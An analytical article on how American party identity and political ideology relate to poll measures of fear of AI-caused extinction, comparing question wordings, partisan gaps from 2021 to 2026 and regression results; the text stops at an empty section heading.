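# Political ideology and party identity as predictors of AI catastrophe estimates

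## How surveys measure politics, trust and fear of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability, or rating of likelihood, that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some people give a percentage, but polls of the general public more often offer a choice of words, such as "very likely" or "not very likely". The answers depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a Harvard lecture and volunteered their views. Before the talk, their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

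Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so any estimate of its likelihood depends partly on judgements about people and institutions, such as whether companies will be careful and whether officials would notice a danger and respond competently. Americans already split by party on such questions. In a survey of February and March 2026, the polling company YouGov found that 50% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats trusted the US government at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, while 36% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats trusted news organisations to do so. The parties also differ over other catastrophic risks. In the Rethink Priorities poll, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change as the most likely cause of human extinction, while Republicans leaned towards nuclear war. The most commonly proposed remedy for AI risk is regulation, which the parties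 have long argued about. These differences make a political split over AI risk plausible, but it was slow to appear. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026.

### Four kinds of question

A probability question asks how likely an outcome is. In a British example from September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life ...* (2026) asks whether this is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The wording is crude, since someone who puts the chance at 2% could honestly give either answer. It also sets no date, which matters a good deal. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 how likely AI was to end humanity, with no time limit, 44% called it at least somewhat likely, twice the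 share Rethink Priorities found that month with a fifty-year limit, though the answer labels also differed.

Concern items measure how worried people are. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 American citizens in spring 2026, includes the company's usual item, which asks how concerned people are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Other pollsters ask about less severe outcomes. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, compared with 45% for YouGov's question. The polls were six months apart, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to wording, but a threat to human survival is much less severe than extinction.

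The third kind of question asks what overall effect people expect AI to have. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) uses the usual wording, with answers from "very positive" to "very negative", and the company put it to Americans again on 5 November. People can answer "very negative" because of job losses or deepfakes, without thinking about extinction. Results can also vary widely between polls. Rethink Priorities found 48% of adults expecting more good than harm from AI, where the pollster Monmouth University had found 9% a few months earlier. Rethink Priorities was not sure why, but noted that Monmouth's poll was older and smaller, and that it had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have led people to imagine something hostile.

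Policy items ask respondents what should be done about AI. A typical one, from YouGov's spring survey, reads "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be...?", with answers from "much more regulated" to "much less regulated". Responses reflect attitudes to government as well as to AI. In the Rethink Priorities poll, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of a federal agency for AI like the Food and Drug Administration, but support for a pause in AI research did not vary by party, perhaps because people imagined companies pausing voluntarily.

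In its spring survey, YouGov asked the same people the last three kinds of question. It found that 45% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 75% wanted more regulation. So at least 30% wanted more regulation without being at least somewhat concerned about extinction. A party split on regulation is therefore weak evidence of a party split in catastrophe estimates.

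Some surveys ask people to pick the most likely causes of extinction from a list. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, allows up to three choices. The answers show which causes people consider most likely, but not how probable they think each one is. Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, and an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI. Some of that difference seems to come from Republicans who rejected climate change and had to choose another cause.

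### What a concern item picks up

YouGov has asked its concern question since April 2023, which makes it useful for tracking change. In the first round, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI ...* (2023), 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned.

Rethink Priorities objected that people could interpret the question in different ways. Some might weigh the odds and say they are not very concerned because they think extinction is improbable. Others might consider only how bad extinction would be and say they are very concerned. Still others might answer based on their everyday anxiety, which seems to be low. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all.

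YouGov repeated its question within days. This time it first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, put the concern question only to people who had not called this impossible, and moved an alarming question about pausing AI development to later in the survey. The result hardly changed. In the new poll, 46% were concerned, close to the 44% who thought the outcome at least somewhat likely. So the order of the questions had not produced the concern. It is still unclear how closely concern reflects perceived likelihood, though, because other threats in the same poll drew very different answers to the two questions. For example, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. Age groups also differed more in their concern about extinction than in how likely they thought it was.

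Thinking an AI catastrophe is likely is also different from treating AI as a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought extinction by AI likely, while 6% named AI among their top two issues.

If liberals and conservatives both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, but only liberals find that alarming, a survey question about concern will show a gap between two groups whose estimates are identical. People with different estimates can also give the same answer. The gap in concern that has opened since 2023 could reflect changed estimates, a changed sense of how much risk is tolerable, or a change in what people think they are telling the pollster.

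### Party, ideology, libertarian views and trust

Party identification is the party a person says they belong to or lean towards. Gallup, an American polling company, asks people whether they are Republicans, Democrats or independents, and then asks the independents which party they lean towards. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that 27% of adults identified with each party in 2025 on the first question alone. With leaners included, 47% were Democratic and 42% Republican, and 10% leaned neither way. A party gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on the same question, may include or exclude leaners.

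Ideology is where people place themselves between liberal and conservative or, in much of the world, between left and right. Gallup's scale runs from very liberal to very conservative. Party and ideology overlap only partly. In 2025, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative, but only 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal and 32% called themselves moderate. The overlap was smaller in 1994, when 25% of Democrats called themselves liberal. If fear of AI follows ideology more than party, the gap between liberals and conservatives will be larger than the gap between the parties, because the Democratic average includes many moderates.

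*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study in the United States and Britain, places respondents on a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right). Its score for perceived AI risk combines agreement with four statements, so it does not measure fear of catastrophe separately. One statement is that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats, and the others concern unemployment, loss of control over our lives and military escalation.

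Surveys identify libertarians, people who favour individual freedom and a small state, either by asking whether they use the label or by scoring their answers on a scale, and the two methods pick out different people. In 2013 the American research organisation PRRI built a Libertarian Orientation Scale from nine questions on national security, economic policy and personal liberty (Brookings, 2013). It classed 7% of Americans as consistent libertarians and another 15% as leaning that way. When asked directly, 13% took the label, though PRRI's Jones thought people held it "fairly loosely" (Religion News Service, 2013). Pew Research Center's *In search of libertarians* found that 11% claimed the label and knew what it meant, and that on many issues their views differed little from everyone else's. The word is used differently in Britain, where the National Centre for Social Research's *Artificial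 intelligence* (2025) places people on a left/right scale and a separate libertarian/authoritarian scale. The second scale measures attitudes to authority and social order, so a British "libertarian" may well want a large state.

Institutional trust is confidence that government, companies, scientists or the press are competent and honest. Gallup reads out a list of institutions and asks whether people have a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in each. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 20% of adults gave large technology companies one of the top two answers, including 29% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats. Trust is less stable than party or ideology. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the party gap has changed direction with the president. Republicans were 13 points more confident than Democrats on average in 2026, but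 Democrats were more confident under Joe Biden. A study that relates trust in government to fear of AI may therefore find a different relationship under a different president.

### Gaps, correlations and margins of error

A percentage-point gap is a subtraction. If 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trust the government with technology, the gap is 21 points.

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square is the variance explained, the share of the differences between people's answers that a trait accounts for. Even large gaps between groups can explain little of the variance. For example, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026. If the two groups are equal in size, the correlation between ideology and concern is about 0.17, and ideology explains about 3% of the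 variance, so most of the disagreement is within each group. Several traits together often explain little more. The research group Clearer Thinking put politics and demographic traits into one model of concern about AI and explained 8% of the variance, with no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern.

A regression predicts a survey answer from several traits at once. The coefficient on a trait is the predicted difference between people who differ in that trait but match on all the others in the model, which is what "with other traits held fixed" means. Researchers use regressions because political groups also differ in other traits. Among the libertarians in PRRI's survey, 68% were men and 62% were under 50, and in YouGov's 2023 poll adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. A raw comparison of libertarians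 with everybody else is therefore partly a comparison of younger men with everybody else.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences for regulating AI, includes a regression with 14,239 observations. In one of its models, the coefficient for people on the left is 0.088, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.058, so it could easily be zero. The coefficient for people who see AI as a high risk is 0.634, with a standard error of 0.074. But the model holds perceived risk, trust in government and its other variables fixed, so if ideology affects policy views by changing how risky AI seems, the ideology coefficient doesn't include that effect.

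Polls also have a margin of error, the range around a figure that should contain the true one in 95 polls out of 100. It widens as the group shrinks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives ±3.5 points for its 1,330 respondents and about ±5 for each half of them. YouGov's spring survey has a margin of ±3.8 points for the whole sample, but it reached only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans. Adjusting for those smaller numbers gives roughly ±7 for each party and ±10 for the difference between them. The four-point party gap that YouGov recorded on the end of the human race is well within that margin. Libertarians are 7% of the public, so a poll of 1,000 includes about 70 of them, and the margin for that group is at least ±12.

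### Two readings of a correlation

If a survey avoids these problems and finds that politics predicts catastrophe estimates, one possible explanation is value contamination. This means that people's desires or group loyalty have shifted their factual estimates away from what they would conclude from the evidence alone. For example, someone who dislikes regulation might downplay a danger that seems to call for it.

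The other interpretation is that people with the same political outlook tend to share certain factual beliefs, some of which are relevant to the estimate. Someone who thinks regulators are incompetent, for example, has a reason to expect them to miss a dangerous system, and so to give a higher estimate, even if wishes and loyalties play no part.

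## The American party gap in fear of AI catastrophe, 2021 to 2026

For several years, American polls showed little political difference in fear of AI catastrophe. In 2023 Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think that AI could one day threaten human existence, though Republicans were more worried about AI in daily life. In 2026 Democrats were more worried on nearly every question, by about five to twenty-five percentage points.

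Most of these polls were run only once, and their questions are worded so differently that a gap of seven points in one poll and ten in the next doesn't show that the gap grew. Evidence of any change comes mainly from two questions that pollsters have repeated over several years. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, and YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will end the human race.

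### Questions about catastrophe

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, asked voters whether AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. 76% agreed, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Agreeing was easy, because respondents only had to think such a threat was possible at some point in the future. Far fewer people expressed concern in response to YouGov's more demanding question that year, but the gap was also three points, in this case between liberals and conservatives. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so the safest reading of the 2023 results is that politics made no difference to fear of extinction.

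The first poll in which Democrats were more worried than Republicans came two years later. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) report their April 2025 national survey at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It found that 56% of Americans, including 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said AI would threaten the future of humanity. Eichen and colleagues interpreted this as agreement between the parties, and a seven-point gap is small by American standards. If the survey had about a thousand respondents, as such surveys often do, chance alone could have produced the gap. "The future of humanity" is also a vague phrase, so someone who expects mass unemployment, or a public that can no longer tell true from false, could agree without having extinction in mind.

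YouGov then asked 2,177 adult citizens, between 18 February and 1 March 2026, how concerned they were that a technology of any kind would cause the end of the human race. Overall, 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. The margin of error was about three points for the full sample. If each party made up about a third of the sample, the margin on the difference between them was about seven points, so the nine-point gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The question didn't mention AI, and some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The parties were only four points apart in YouGov's spring survey, which did name AI, but the two results are compatible given the margins.

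The same poll covered other fears about technology, and most of them divided the parties far more. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be concerned about technology's effect on the environment (75% against 39%), economic inequality (70% against 44%) and discrimination (also 70% against 44%). Republicans were more likely to be concerned about its effect on moral values (75% against 63%). People's fears about technology tended to follow what their party already cared about. Human extinction was not a usual concern of either party, which may be why it divided them less.

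In September 2026, Politico polled more than 2,000 adults. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump. Of the polls with a political breakdown, this one comes closest to asking for a catastrophe estimate, because respondents chose from a range of likelihoods instead of rating their worry. A YouGov poll that month repeated the 2023 concern question and found a much wider gap by ideology, of 17 points.

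In the table, a positive gap means that Democrats, liberals or Harris voters were the more worried group.

| When | Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Policy Institute, voters | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| 2023 | YouGov, adults | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
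| April 2025 | UMass Amherst, in Eichen and colleagues, adults | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| 18 Feb to 1 March 2026 | YouGov, 2,177 adult citizens | Concerned that any technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| September 2026 | Politico, in Landymore, over 2,000 adults | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | +10 |
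| September 2026 | YouGov, adults | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 |

Only the two YouGov rows on AI can be compared directly. From the first to the second, the share of liberals who were concerned rose by 19 points and the share of conservatives fell by one, so liberals accounted for almost all of the 20-point swing. Chance is unlikely to explain the change among liberals, since its margin of error would have been roughly ten points even if each poll had reached only 300 of them.

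Changes in who identifies as liberal don't explain it either. YouGov interviewed different people in the two years, and some of the liberals of 2026 may have called themselves moderates in 2023. But even if one in ten had, and all of them were worried about extinction, 57% of the remaining liberals would still have been worried, compared with 42% of liberals in 2023.

It is harder to say when liberals' views changed, because the two readings are more than three years apart and the second came in an unusual month. Landymore notes that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on America's leading AI companies to slow down together. A reading taken then may overstate how worried liberals will be a year later. The news could also have frightened liberals more than conservatives, or politicians'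 reactions could have widened the gap between them. But earlier polls, in 2025 and early 2026, already showed Democrats more worried than Republicans, so it is unlikely that the whole gap opened in a few weeks.

### Questions about AI in general

Pew's question covers much more than catastrophe. It asks whether AI's growing role in everyday life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Across the six rounds reported in Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed within two points of that since.

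The total stayed steady while the parties converged. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in both 2021 and 2023. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the share among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share was 50% in June 2025, down nine points from 2023, which implies a 2023 share of about 59% and a gap that year of about 13 points.

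From 2021 to 2023, worry rose by roughly the same amount in both parties, and Republicans remained more worried than Democrats. From 2023 to 2025, it rose five points among Democrats and fell nine among Republicans, which eliminated the gap. The Republican decline accounted for about two thirds of this shift. YouGov found the reverse, with a change among liberals while conservatives stayed about as worried as before.

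The Pew and YouGov series measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Pew asks people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. A Republican who started using a chatbot at work in 2024 and liked it could move from "more concerned" to "equally concerned and excited" without thinking extinction any less likely. Probably many did something like this, since only about one in ten in either party was more excited than concerned in 2025. YouGov's question leaves out the benefits, and conservatives' answers to it showed as much worry in 2026 as in 2023.

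Age groups also moved in opposite directions while overall concern held steady. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that 52% of adults were mainly concerned about AI in both 2023 and June 2026. Over that period, the share rose from 42% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Some of the apparent political shift may therefore be generational, because political groups differ in age.

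Polls with other wordings found Democrats clearly more negative about AI than Republicans in 2026. Fox News (2026) reported on a survey of voters from 17 to 20 April in which 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI. Since 53% of Republicans viewed it favourably, no more than 47% can have been unfavourable, so the gap was at least 14 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll run for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

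The widest gap was in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten respondents, including majorities of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The parties differed more on other government priorities, with Republicans more likely to pick economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more likely to pick limiting harm to the environment.

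| When | Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 Nov 2021 | Pew, in Anderson and Bishop and Tech Brew, adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 31% | about 46% | about −15 |
| 31 July to 6 Aug 2023 | Pew, in Anderson and Bishop, adults | Same | 46% | about 59% | about −13 |
| 9 to 15 June 2025 | Pew, in Anderson and Bishop, 5,023 adults | Same | 51% | 50% | +1 |
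| 17 Feb to 20 March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 adults | AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 45% | 38% | +7 |
| 17 to 20 April 2026 | Fox News, voters | Unfavourable view of AI | 61% | 47% at most | +14 or more |
| 16 June to 19 July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults | AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 41% | 36% | +5 |
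| 18 to 21 Sept 2026 | Economist/YouGov, adults | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Published 8 Oct 2026 | AP-NORC, in Fortune, adults | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about +25 |

On the seriousness of AI's risks, independents were eight points below Democrats and sixteen above Republicans. In the Fox survey, 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, and in Annenberg's summer poll 46% expected it to have a negative impact on the country. Both figures were higher than among Democrats, though only slightly in the Fox survey. On these general questions, Republicans stand apart by being less worried than everybody else, which fits the fall in Republican worry after 2023 in the Pew series. Democratic alarm therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

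### Forecasts divide the parties less than policy

Respondents to the Annenberg surveys answer both a forecast question and a policy question. The first is whether the impact of AI on the United States over the next ten years will be positive, negative or equally both. The second is whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact, a gap of 5 points. The gap on regulation was 22 points, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little.

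With 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the sample, and after allowing for Annenberg's weighting, the margin of error on each gap is about seven points. The forecast gap could therefore be zero, but the regulation gap is too large for that. The earlier round, in February and March, found gaps of 7 points on the forecast and 24 on regulation. It adds less evidence than a second poll normally would, because 1,241 of the summer respondents had also taken part in the spring.

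Public accounts of these surveys have tended to stress agreement. In a press release on the spring round, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) said that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little, but the share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. Eichen and colleagues wrote that the parties were "of one mind" on regulation, although 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. They also reported that party had no significant effect after controlling for ideology, income, age and other traits.

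The pattern also appears in the other polls that asked both kinds of question, though less strongly.

| Poll | Forecast | Gap | Policy question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, in Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | +7 | AI should be strictly regulated | +12 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb to March 2026 | Negative impact on the US | +7 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | +24 |
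| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July 2026 | Negative impact on the US | +5 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | +22 |
| Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | +10 | AI development should pause | +14 |

In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, while 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters thought companies should keep building powerful AI because of its benefits. Since 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of disaster, at least 16% of all Trump voters must have seen that risk without supporting a pause.

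The gap on regulation is larger partly because the Annenberg question asks people to judge what the government has done, and in 2026 the administration was Republican. Republicans who didn't answer "too little" mostly answered "about the right amount" (31%, against 12% of Democrats). Few people in either party said "too much" (9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats). If a general dislike of regulation were behind the gap, one might expect more Republicans to say "too much". This inference isn't secure, because there was little federal regulation of AI, and people who oppose regulation on principle could be content with that. But Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. If answers about regulation depend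 on who is in office, the Annenberg gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed.

Answers to the policy questions also moved separately from the forecasts. Between spring and summer, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, with increases of 15 points among Republicans, to 54%, and 12 points among Democrats, to 69%. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A growing belief that AI would be bad for the country therefore doesn't explain the increased opposition to data centres.

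Democrats and Republicans differ on some forecasts as much as they do on regulation. Annenberg also asked what impact AI would have on thirteen areas of life. Democrats were more likely to expect a negative impact in all of them, by an average of 11 points.

The gap was 21 points for the environment (58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans), 16 for jobs and 15 for the economy, but 6 for mental health and 4 for medical research. The parties therefore differ less on forecasts than on policy for the overall question, and for catastrophe in the polls that asked about it, but not for every forecast. When a forecast involves something the parties already argue about, such as the environment, the gap is about as wide as the one on regulation.

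### Why the gap ran from 10 points to 25 in one autumn

Between September and early October 2026, four polls put the gap at 10, 17, 24 and about 25 points. The results differ because the polls compared different groups (Harris and Trump voters, liberals and conservatives, Democrats and Republicans) and asked different questions, not because opinion changed that much in a month.

Part of the difference comes from how extreme a view each question describes. Suppose that worry about AI follows a bell curve with the same spread in each party, and that the Democratic average is half a standard deviation higher. If half of Republicans agree with a statement, 69% of Democrats will, a gap of 19 points. If only 5% of Republicans agree with a more extreme statement, about 13% of Democrats will, a gap of 8 points, even though the underlying difference between the parties is the same.

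The same reasoning, run backwards, gives the distance between the two curves that would produce the published figures. That distance is 0.27 standard deviations for Politico's question about destroying humanity, 0.43 for YouGov's concern question, 0.63 for the question on "very serious" risks, and 0.67 for AP-NORC's question on speed. These estimates are rough, since real answers needn't follow a bell curve, but they differ too much for the position of the line to be the whole explanation. The parties disagreed more about AI's risks in general, and about its speed, than about whether it might destroy humanity.

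The Annenberg results would lead one to expect this. "The risks of AI" include its effects on jobs and the environment, about which Democrats are much more pessimistic, and respondents who have those effects in mind will answer accordingly. Saying that AI is developing "too fast" comes close to saying that somebody should slow it down, so that question partly measures policy views. The Politico question covers only the likelihood of one outcome, and it produced the smallest gap of the four.

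The answer options matter too. Pew and Annenberg both offer a middle option, which more than a third of people choose. Their most recent party gaps, one point and five points respectively, are the smallest among the general questions. People who lean only slightly one way can choose the middle option, but a question that forces a choice or asks only about concern would push them to one side.

Question wording changes the measured level of fear at least as much as it changes the party gap. The share of Politico's respondents who saw at least a moderate chance of destruction was more than twice the share of voters who called extinction likely in Jain's June poll. People who give the same answer can also have different threats in mind. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in September which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting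 on their own. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans did worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Policy answers are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. When Politico asked whether AI was now advanced enough that development should pause, 48% agreed. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. A party gap on a "pause" therefore depends on whether the poll offers a milder option.

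About 17% of Americans in the Politico poll said they were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to say so. The whole ten-point gap between the two groups came from people who thought the chance was moderate or high but weren't almost certain.

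## How much politics explains beside other traits, and outside the United States

American liberals are on average younger than conservatives, more likely to be women, and less likely to be religious. If women worry more about AI than men do, liberals will look more worried than conservatives in polls even if politics has no influence. Religion could instead hide a political gap, because religious people also seem to worry somewhat more.

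A regression avoids this problem by comparing people who match on the other traits. Researchers ran several on American attitudes to AI between 2023 and 2025, and party and ideology had almost no effect on general concern. But all of them predate the wide gap of September 2026, and most predicted worry or policy views, not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Party and ideology with other traits held fixed

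Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) report the fullest set of coefficients in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. They surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and measured concern as the average rating of eight worries, each on a scale from 1 to 7. They also asked whether people supported further development of AI, whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and whether it would be good or bad for areas such as jobs and healthcare. The party coefficients compare Republicans and Democrats with everybody else.

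| Outcome, each from 1 to 7 | Republican | Democrat | Female | Uses AI tools | Religiosity, per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about eight outcomes | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.27 | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| Support for developing AI further | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.36 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.28 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Effects will be positive | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

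None of the eight party coefficients is statistically significant at the 5% level, while sex and use of AI tools are significant for every outcome. The closest to significance is the 0.15 for Democrats in the last row, which would mean they are more optimistic than other people.

The study behind this null result probably could have found an effect. Its fit statistics imply that concern scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points among people who match on every trait in the model. Democrats scored 0.04 points below Republicans, but allowing for sampling error, their true score might have been about 0.15 points above, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The bell-curve method used above put liberals and conservatives 0.43 standard deviations apart in YouGov's September 2026 poll, and a gap of that size would have shown up in 2024.

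It might not have shown up for extinction, which was not among the eight worries. The closest was that robots could become conscious, and others included faked election photos and kindergarten children befriending robot kittens. The regressions also left out age and controlled for three beliefs through which party may affect concern. One was whether "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should have the freedom to innovate, and each extra point of agreement lowered concern by 0.17. If Republicans worry less because they want innovators left alone, the model attributes that difference to the belief and none of it to party.

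*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes the Clearer Thinking study, which surveyed 403 American adults in October 2025. The study averaged scores from 0 to 4 on sixteen worries, ranging from deepfakes and scams to autonomous weapons and the suffering of AI systems. Two traits had effects that were both significant and more than negligible. Women scored 0.25 higher than men, and each step up in spirituality added 0.12. Politics, age, education, income, religiosity and knowledge of AI made no appreciable difference.

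The model included separate scales for overall, fiscal and social conservatism, which overlap heavily. The coefficient on overall conservatism therefore compares people who are equally conservative on fiscal and social questions, and such people differ little in overall conservatism. All three coefficients could miss significance even if politics had some effect. The whole model explained 8% of the variance, which is a better guide because it is the most that all the traits, including politics, could explain together. But twelve irrelevant traits would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of 403, and the usual correction lowers the 8% to about 5%.

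Two of the sixteen worries, taken individually, did correlate with ideology. Conservatives were less concerned about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). The parties already fight over both subjects, which also showed some of the widest party gaps in YouGov's poll of early 2026.

The UMass Amherst finding that party had no significant effect on views about regulation also needs careful interpretation, because Eichen and colleagues held ideology fixed. Their regression compares, for example, a conservative Republican with a conservative Democrat. The party coefficient therefore leaves out most of the difference between the parties, which lies in how many conservatives each contains.

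Rethink Priorities modeled the perceived likelihood of extinction from AI in its April 2023 survey of Americans. It highlighted a trend by age rather than politics, with older people less inclined to think extinction at all likely.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey best suited to the question, because it asked for percentages. In October 2023, 396 registered voters moved a slider from 0% to 100% for each of eighteen harms, including human extinction "in the next decade or two". The survey recorded party identification but used it only to weight the sample, so the paper reports no party effect. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could estimate a party effect, but the test would be weak because the weighting leaves the sample about as informative as 140 unweighted voters. If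 the true correlation between politics and the extinction estimate were 0.17, such a sample would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

### What a 17-point gap says about one person

That figure of 0.17 is the correlation implied by YouGov's September 2026 poll, if liberals and conservatives are equally numerous. If 100 of each answered as YouGov's respondents did, 61 liberals and 44 conservatives would be concerned that AI will end humanity, or 105 people out of 200.

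Ideology explains 2.9% of the variance in concern. If each concerned person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, the average is 0.525 and the variance is 0.525 × 0.475, or about 0.249. The liberal average is 0.085 above the overall average and the conservative average is 0.085 below it, so the variance between the groups is 0.085 squared, or about 0.0072. Dividing 0.0072 by 0.249 gives the 2.9%, and the square root of that share is 0.17.

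Among 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, 61 of the liberals and 44 of the conservatives are concerned. Someone guessing each person's answer without knowing their politics would do best to say "concerned" every time, and would be right 105 times out of 200. Someone who knew everyone's ideology would do best to say "concerned" for the liberals and "not concerned" for the conservatives, and would be right 117 times, or 12 more. A randomly chosen liberal and conservative give the same answer 49% of the time. Only the liberal is concerned in 34% of pairs, and only the conservative in 17%.

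The gap gets news coverage because polls report averages. Other influences on a person's answer, such as temperament, a recent news story or how they understood the question, mostly cancel out over several hundred people, leaving the political difference. They don't cancel out when the aim is to predict one person's answer. Politicians deal with groups, so a 17-point gap can still change what a party does about AI.

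The 3% is approximate. Yes-or-no answers don't record how worried people are, and if worry follows a bell curve, the same gap implies that ideology explains about 4% of the variation in worry. The calculation also leaves out moderates. If they made up a third of the public and fell halfway between the other two groups, ideology would explain about 2% of the variation in the answers.

Few other traits predict concern about AI much better than politics does. Travis M. called the correlation between conservatism and worry about inequality very slight, but at −0.22 it was stronger than the one behind YouGov's headline. In the same study, being a woman had a 0.17 correlation with fearing autonomous weapons. In September 2026, ideology predicted concern about extinction about as poorly as sex had predicted concern about autonomous weapons a year earlier.

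### Sex, age, religion and use of AI

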